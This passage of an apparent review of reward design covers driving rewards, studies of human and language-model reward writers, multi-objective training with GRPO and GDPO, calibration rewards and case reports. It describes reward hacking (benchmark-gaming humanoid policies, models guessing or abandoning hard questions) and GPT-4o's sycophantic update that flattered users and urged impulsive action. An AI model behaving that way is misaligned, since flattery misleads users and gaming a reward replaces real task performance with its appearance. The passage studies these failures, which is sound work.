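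They also complain that most papers just add up the terms, which they say gives safety the same weight as progress. That claim is too strong, because the size of a penalty inside a term works as a weight. One of the papers they list deducts at least 500 points for a collision and 0.1 for each time step. Yet that paper's reward broke even at one crash per kilometre, so a penalty that looks large can be far too small.

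Abouelazm and colleagues found only one general method for validating a driving reward, the eight checks. They add that the checks are hard to apply by hand because someone has to think of the bad behaviour a reward might encourage. The crash-versus-parked comparison avoids this difficulty because it uses the same two trips every time, but it can reveal only one kind of fault.

Shaping also remains common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a bonus for staying near the lane's centre, combined with the usual safety terms, can leave a car trailing slow vehicles. The survey repeats Knox and colleagues' advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", but still defends shaping until there is a better way to speed up learning.

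The risk calculation gives much the same result for *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark that publishes the weights of two rewards. Both give 2 points for reaching the goal, but the simple version deducts 0.5 for a collision and the complex version deducts 3. Suppose a car collects the goal reward once per trip and a parked car scores 0. Under the simple version, a car that crashes four times for every completed trip scores the same as a parked car. Under the complex version, ignoring its smaller terms, so does a car that crashes twice for every three completed trips.

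All these rewards come from research papers. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and researchers usually judge the finished agent by other measures, such as how often it reaches its destination. The audits therefore provide little evidence about the rewards companies use in vehicles on public roads.

### A survey and an experiment with practitioners

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design reward functions, a process that an audit of the finished formula does not cover. They surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward for a small grid world.

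The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water to drink. A run lasts 200 steps, and the aim is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.

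A reward function that gave 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added some form of shaping.

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by calculating the policy that maximises it. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. Participants knew that the reward had to work in every layout, so the other 53 per cent had failed to encode the task.

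The study also looked for overfitting, meaning the design of a reward that works with one learning algorithm but poorly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if a rejected reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was an average of four more steps without hunger in each 200-step run, so some of the 15 may have lost little. Others lost a great deal, including one participant who rejected a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs with one of the algorithms and submitted one that gave about 1,000.

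A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the experiment, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the first, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm also reordered the rewards in most comparisons, although those tests used only 107 rewards.

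### Scoring each step by itself

Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by grading how good each situation was. Under this method, being neither hungry nor thirsty gets the highest number, being both gets the lowest, and the other situations fall in between. The method doesn't account for how long the agent can stay in each situation, which matters because the agent maximises the total over the whole run.

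One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and −0.05 for being both. Suppose that the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids that participants used, and that thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average. The agent walks to the food for 9 steps, eats for one, and walks back hungry and thirsty for 9:

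9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 5.05

If the agent had stayed beside the water for those 19 steps, hungry but never thirsty for long, it would have collected about 9.5. The best policy is therefore to stand at the water and never eat. When the food is only 3 steps away, the agent can eat for seven steps before thirst returns. The round trip then earns 8.35 in 13 steps, compared with 6.5 for staying, so the same four reward values produce the right behaviour. These figures are rough averages, but Booth and colleagues tested this reward exactly and reached the same two conclusions.

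The same participant had said aloud during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would stay at the water and collect it instead of looking for food. About 30 per cent of participants commented on rewards adding up. Evidently, participants who knew the principle did not reliably apply it, even with only four numbers to choose.

Booth and colleagues point out that they tested only one task. The participants had an hour and were new to the problem, so engineers who spend months on a system may do better. But real designers have more terms to balance and usually have no agreed measure of success to check those terms against.

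### Choosing and tuning weights with help

Two later studies compared practitioners working with and without an alignment score, which measures how closely a reward function's rankings of pairs of runs match a person's. With no ties, the score is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use the example of a reward that gives a car 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, which beats parking, although most people would rather leave it parked. The reward agrees with people on the other five of the six comparisons, so it gets a fairly good score of 0.67 despite a dangerous error about risk.

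Researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the same food-and-water grid, with and without a score based on a ranking of sample runs. Without the score, participants picked the better reward function 65 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of participants did no better than guessing. With the score, participants picked correctly 93 per cent of the time. But the researchers had ranked those runs by the task's true measure of success, so the score gave participants information that a designer often lacks.

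In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All held a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They could compare their reward's scores with an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of video clips, but could not train an agent to see what behavior the reward produced.

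The five participants without the alignment score adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. The six with the score made about 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts. The groups were so small that one person could change these averages a lot. The spread reported for the group without the score is consistent with one reward working almost every time and the other four almost never working.

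The study also gave participants the right eight attributes, so it tested only whether they could weight them. Participants could not also fail by leaving out an objective.

### Rewards written by language models

Some researchers now have language models write the reward. In a typical system, the model writes several candidate formulas, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. This is largely the old trial-and-error process done faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. Later rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the formulas are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts their weights.

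The study also found faults in rewards that people wrote. The researchers judged agents partly by the reward functions that come with standard benchmarks. In one benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine scored more than 75 per cent on the benchmark's reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned comparable scores.

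In another benchmark, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the main reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A separate reward for the patient's preferences did give it a poor score, a judgment few people would dispute. The only raters were two of the study's authors, and they agreed less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether it completed the task.

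A more detailed description of the true reward may not help a language model much when it writes a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Google's Gemini 3 to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving. They compared each reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs with the true reward's ranking. Even when they gave the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward, its reward was often no closer to the true one than a reward written with no description.

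## Experiments with language models trained on several rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. A run is usually one answer to one prompt. Many developers now score each answer on several objectives, such as correctness, length and format, and add up the scores.

A program can check some objectives automatically by comparing a final answer with the known one, running code against tests or counting words. Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to check, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. They can also have another language model score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) used a rubric in *SAW* to give summaries of Reddit posts separate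 scores from 0 to 10 for quality and conciseness.

Most of the experiments below used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger, so the exact numbers may not carry over to them.

### How adding up scores loses information

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The training program adds up each answer's scores and then calculates its advantage:

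advantage = (answer's total − group's average total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

The standard deviation measures how widely the totals are spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, shows what this formula does with two yes-or-no rewards and two answers. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages stay the same because the formula divides by the spread of the totals. Training therefore pushes the model no harder towards an answer that meets both criteria than towards one that meets only one.

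Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds up the results:

| Criteria met by the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None and one | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| None and both | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One and both | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| The same number | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

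*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which adopts GDPO, describes two more problems with adding rewards before normalising them. The reward with the largest scale dominates the total, and when rewards move in opposite directions, the totals can be so close together that noise looks like a signal. Suppose one answer scores 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, while another scores 0 and 1.01. Their totals differ by only 0.01, but GRPO still gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO gives both an advantage of zero because their normalised scores cancel.

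Liu and colleagues overstate how finely GDPO distinguishes between answers in one example, where two answers meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. They write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights it gives all three an advantage of zero, for the same reason as in the brevity example.

In their first experiment, they trained models to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy, with 80.7 per cent of answers in the right format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. They also tried a simpler fix for GRPO, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, but the smaller model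 then never learned the format.

He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling comparison with a newer version of the test. GDPO did better on the smaller model (33.8 against 32.6 per cent) but worse on the larger one (35.6 against 36.3). They point out that once nearly every answer scores well on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and normalising each reward separately magnifies them. In their example with four answers, random differences of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score become ±1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a real difference on the other reward.

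### An easy objective and a hard one

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve competition mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 for staying within the limit. Writing less was much easier to learn than solving more problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score fell. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

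The obvious remedy is to give the length reward a smaller weight. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam. In the "only if correct" rows, an answer could earn the length point only if it was correct.

| Method | Length reward | Length weight | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
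| GRPO | Always available | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Always available | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | Always available | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% |
| GDPO | Always available | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Always available | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% |

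Halving the length weight hardly changed how many answers went over the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights do not reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than another. Accuracy under GRPO did rise as the length weight fell, but it stayed below that of the original model.

GRPO's formula explains part of this. On a hard problem, every answer in the group may be wrong. The totals then differ only because of the length reward, and dividing by their spread cancels the length weight. A weight of 0.25 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1, so on such problems the model learns only to be brief. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so they still have some effect.

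Rewarding short answers only when they are correct changes how answers rank. With equal weights, the original reward gives 1 point to a short wrong answer and 1 point to a long correct one. The conditional reward gives 0 to the short wrong answer, 1 to the long correct one, and 2 to a short correct one. More generally, the designer can grant the easier reward only when the harder one reaches some threshold. Meeting an extra criterion then never lowers the total, whereas it could under the *EvoIdeator* reward for scientific ideas.

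With the conditional reward and GDPO, the model was slightly more accurate than before training and went over the limit far less often. Adjusting the weight also began to have the effect a designer would expect. The AIME has 30 questions, so a gap of three points is only about one question. But the pattern is similar in the average over five mathematics tests, which was 70.4 per cent for GDPO with the conditional reward, 68.8 with the original reward and 68.0 before training.

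### When the weights failed to steer

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev compared four ways of weighting the objectives in a reward. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flow charts. Software scored each chart from 0 to 1 for following the rules of the notation, for readability, and for faithfulness to a reference chart. A chart that the software could not use received −1. One reward weighted the three scores equally, and the other three rewards each gave one score three times the weight of either remaining score.

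| Weights | Llama: rules | Llama: readability | Llama: faithfulness | Qwen: rules | Qwen: readability | Qwen: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 |
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| More on rules | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 |
| More on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
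| More on faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 |

With Llama, giving a quality more weight always lowered its score compared with equal weights. With Qwen, more weight on readability improved readability but lowered the score for the rules. More weight on faithfulness also improved readability, but faithfulness fell slightly. Rombach and colleagues suggest that readability is the easiest score to raise because a model can always draw a simpler chart.

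Under the weights that favour rules, the Llama model trained with equal weights would score 0.86, while the model trained on those weights scored 0.68. The reward functions therefore didn't cause Llama's poor results, since they gave the better model a higher score and training failed to produce it.

Chance also had a large effect on the results. Rombach and colleagues tested two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward, programmed separately. Llama's score for rules was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. When they skipped an earlier stage of training on example charts, the two versions gave 0.664 and 0.839, and a reward with extra weight on faithfulness scored higher than either version on both rules and faithfulness. Qwen's fall in faithfulness, from 0.567 to 0.548, is about as large as the gap between its scores with the two identical rewards. Rombach and colleagues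 recommend equal weights as the default, but differences this large between identical rewards weaken the case for that advice.

After a smaller change, in which an unusable chart earned 0 instead of −1, Qwen learned to draw nearly the same simple chart for every description. These charts scored 0.964 for readability and 0.750 for rules. They averaged 0.75 across the three scores, compared with 0.79 for the model trained with the −1 penalty, so drawing nearly the same chart every time didn't maximise the reward Qwen was trained on. The same change made no significant difference to Llama.

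### Changing the weights during training

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), an early alternative to fixed weights, Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues treated harmlessness as a constraint. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a separate model to predict each judgement. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier as the weight on harmlessness. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53 per cent to about 2 per cent. Like the van's limit on comfort, the limit on harm applied to the average, so individual answers could still be harmful.

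Later methods adjust weights according to how much the model can still learn. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. At each step, their main method calculates the change to the model's parameters that would improve each objective. It raises an objective's weight if that change is large and would also help the others. The weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

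With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method reached 83.6 per cent accuracy with answers averaging 650 tokens, while three sets of fixed weights reached 83.0 to 83.6 per cent with 831 to 861 tokens. This comparison used a learning rate that shrank during training. In another of the paper's experiments, which kept the learning rate constant, fixed weights that favoured brevity and clarity reached 83.7 per cent with 650 tokens. The training settings may therefore matter as much as the moving weights. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on two models, from the Llama and Mistral families, whose accuracy fell as their answers got shorter.

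Their method is slow because it needs a separate calculation for each objective. When He and colleagues tried it with two rewards, each training step took more than two and a half times as long. Their own method adds less than 3 per cent to the time. It divides each reward's standard deviation by its average and gives more weight to rewards with a high ratio, on the grounds that a model has little left to learn from a reward that varies little. On the larger tool-calling model, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent, but GRPO's by only 0.1 percentage points.

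On the Reddit summaries, their method raised the combined rubric score under GRPO from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. The original model scored 14.7. The same language model judged the summaries in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

Adjusting the weights during training can also just improve some objectives while worsening others. *APEX* (2026) used a similar method to adjust the weights of four rewards for an image generator, after finding that the reward with the most variation dominates training when the weights are equal. Compared with fixed weights, adaptive weights raised the aesthetic score from 5.51 to 5.92 but lowered the accuracy of text in the images from 0.88 to 0.83.

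### Optimising a reward model too far

Reward models add a further difficulty because they only estimate what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can optimise such an estimate before real quality falls. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. The true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

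The simplest way to optimise is to write many answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, they found that

gain in true reward = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape that also rose and fell. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the decline.

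Reward models have improved since then, but Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, still describe learned reward models and language-model judges as overconfident and easy to game. They trained a judge to give realistic probabilities that an answer is correct, without seeing the answer key, and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model improved at every checkpoint and ended level with one trained on the answer key, while a random reward produced no significant gain. The experiment therefore shows no over-optimisation, but the judge was built on a 27-billion-parameter model, and a more capable model trained with the same judge might find weaknesses that this one did not.

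### What got worse when the reward left it out

A correctness reward usually gives a wrong guess the same score as "I don't know", so it encourages guessing. It also omits calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 factual questions, rewarding it only for correctness. Accuracy on questions of the same kind rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But on six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases the trained model's calibration error matched its share of wrong answers, 37 and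 46 per cent, as it would if the model's stated confidence were always 100 per cent. The lower calibration error on familiar questions seems to have come entirely from higher accuracy.

They then added a term for calibration:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. With this reward, the calibration error was 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on familiar questions was 62.1 per cent, almost the same as before.

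Answers grew from 92 to 249 tokens, mostly because the prompt asked the model to analyse its uncertainty. When told to skip the analysis, the trained model used 113 tokens and its calibration error was still only 0.09.

The relative weight of the two terms affects whether the model tries to answer correctly. If the designer doubled the calibration penalty, the average reward at an honest confidence would be 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. In that case, the model could do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. It would abandon the hardest questions first. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of damage from poorly designed confidence rewards, with accuracy falling mainly on harder questions.

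Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models admit that a mathematics problem lacks the information needed to solve it. Standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on such problems by more than 80 per cent. Making 10 per cent of the training problems unanswerable restored much of their tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

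Rewarding truthfulness alone has the opposite drawback. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained to avoid false statements learned to include less information in their answers, so the researchers had to add countermeasures.

The harm to an omitted objective can be small. *APEX* reports that training an image generator only to produce readable text raised its text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, while its aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.32. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training an image generator only on people's preferences or only on faithfulness to the prompt worsened its score on the other, while training on both with GDPO improved both scores.

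An omitted objective can improve if the included ones depend on it. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write programs that pass tests within a length limit, with no separate reward for avoiding crashes. On one set of programming problems, the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile fell from 29.7 to 13.2 per cent under GDPO, since a program that doesn't run cannot pass its tests. Adding a reward for running without errors cut the share to 2.5 per cent and left the pass rate almost unchanged. On another set, adding this reward cut the share from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent but lowered the pass rate from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent.

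## Case reports from systems in use

Outsiders learn about faulty objectives in working products mostly from case reports, in which a developer, journalist or researcher traces a problem back to what the system was optimising. The table lists five. Three involve systems trained by reinforcement learning. The other two involve systems that make predictions or rank posts, and they resemble the first three only in optimising an imperfect proxy.

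| System | Reinforcement learning? | What the objective scored | What it missed or underweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| American health-risk algorithm | No | Medical costs in the coming year | Illness that goes untreated |
| Facebook's News Feed | Not in the published descriptions | Likes, reactions, comments and shares | Accuracy, and whether a reaction meant approval |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | Several signals, including new ones from users' ratings | Resistance to flattery |
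| ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality | Yes | A playful, nerdy style | Repetition of the same joke |
| Composer, a coding agent | Yes | Users' responses to its work | Work the agent avoided |

### Medical costs in place of illness

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. They use algorithms to choose the patients because these programmes are expensive. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm through the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

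The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and doctors' bias. Untreated illness adds nothing to a patient's medical costs, so a very sick patient could still get a low score.

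Choosing costs was reasonable, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted costs.

This case has the strongest causal evidence of the five, because the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs and target and could train their own models. They trained three models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

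| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The paper's best-known estimate is larger, with the share of Black patients among those who qualify automatically rising from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if the disparity were removed. The 46.5 per cent figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real algorithm has to predict, so changing the algorithm's target would probably change enrolment by less.

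Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was still a test when the paper appeared, although the teams hoped to include the improvement in a later version. The study measured who got selected, not whether anyone's health improved. Like the programme, it assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most.

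### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts for each user. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes it as a machine-learning system with many layers. It gives each post a single score by adding up many weighted factors, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents. Employees chose the weights, much as a designer chooses the weights in a reward function.

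In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that the company responded with a plan to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a metric that gave points for likes, comments and other responses. Even a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as 15 likes, and a reply could count as up to 30.

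Since earlier in 2017, each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") had already counted as five likes, though Facebook had announced only that reactions would affect ranking slightly more than likes (The Next Web, 2017). Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes more effort than a like and so shows a stronger response. But the formula gave an angry reaction the same positive value as a loving one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once encouraged users to show dislike with the angry reaction, although this would lead Facebook to show them more posts of the same kind.

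Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The company had a separate penalty that could halve the score of a post its algorithms classified as harmful. That was enough to demote an average post, which scored a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after losing half.

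Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes in 2018 and one and a half likes in 2020. In 2019, staff proposed treating anger differently, but the company decided against distinguishing between emotions. Some employees had defended anger, and one argued that posts provoking it might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. In September 2020, Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active on the site as before.

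This before-and-after result is the best evidence that the weights did harm, but it can't isolate the effect of the angry reaction, because Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes. Merrill and Oremus do not explain how the data scientists made their comparison. The outside evidence is weaker. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent after the change to "meaningful social interactions", but that report had no feed without the change to compare against.

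Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singles out anger even though the extra weight applied to all five new reactions. Figures from a 2020 document give this some support. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. If each reaction counted as four likes, anger would have supplied 1.7 billion points, against 44 billion from love and 63 billion from likes. But these totals don't separate out the posts that attracted mostly anger, which were the ones that worried Facebook's staff.

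A Facebook spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Post that the metric was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that the company was working to reduce posts that create negative experiences. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. People outside the company did much of the exploiting in this case. Publishers and politicians who wanted a large audience could notice which posts spread and write more like them, so the feed's formula affected what people wrote as well as what they saw.

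### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, the company began restoring the previous version.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in this update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

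Adding a term to a reward function can change which answer scores highest, even if the designer leaves the old weights alone. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9 on average. If the designer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer totals 1.0 and the flattering one 1.05. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not given its weights in either of its accounts.

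Tests before release missed the problem, partly because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version. The users seemed to like it, but such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new reward used the same kind of data, so a model that had learned to win good ratings would naturally do well. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

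The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the change, but not that the ratings did. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. In the laboratory experiments, researchers retrained models without individual rewards, but OpenAI does not report retraining its model without the ratings. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suspected ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets earlier conversations influence new answers. OpenAI agrees that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

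In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had given a slightly different explanation, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two explanations are consistent, because a rating given straight after an answer cannot reflect whether the advice turned out well.

OpenAI promised in that statement to refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the longer account, it mostly described changes to testing. It would add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It did not say there whether the ratings remained part of the reward. The company had also admitted that its research on users' emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. Later that year, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported new tests for emotional reliance.

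### Goblins and broken tool calls

Two later accounts identify the faulty part of the reward more precisely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could then choose, produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

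OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the two creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. A single goblin joke is harmless, but a reward that scores each answer separately cannot account for how often the joke appears in other answers.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where mentions of creatures rose during training by almost the same proportion. OpenAI thinks it spread partly because the company reused model-written answers as examples for later training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too, so it added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool.

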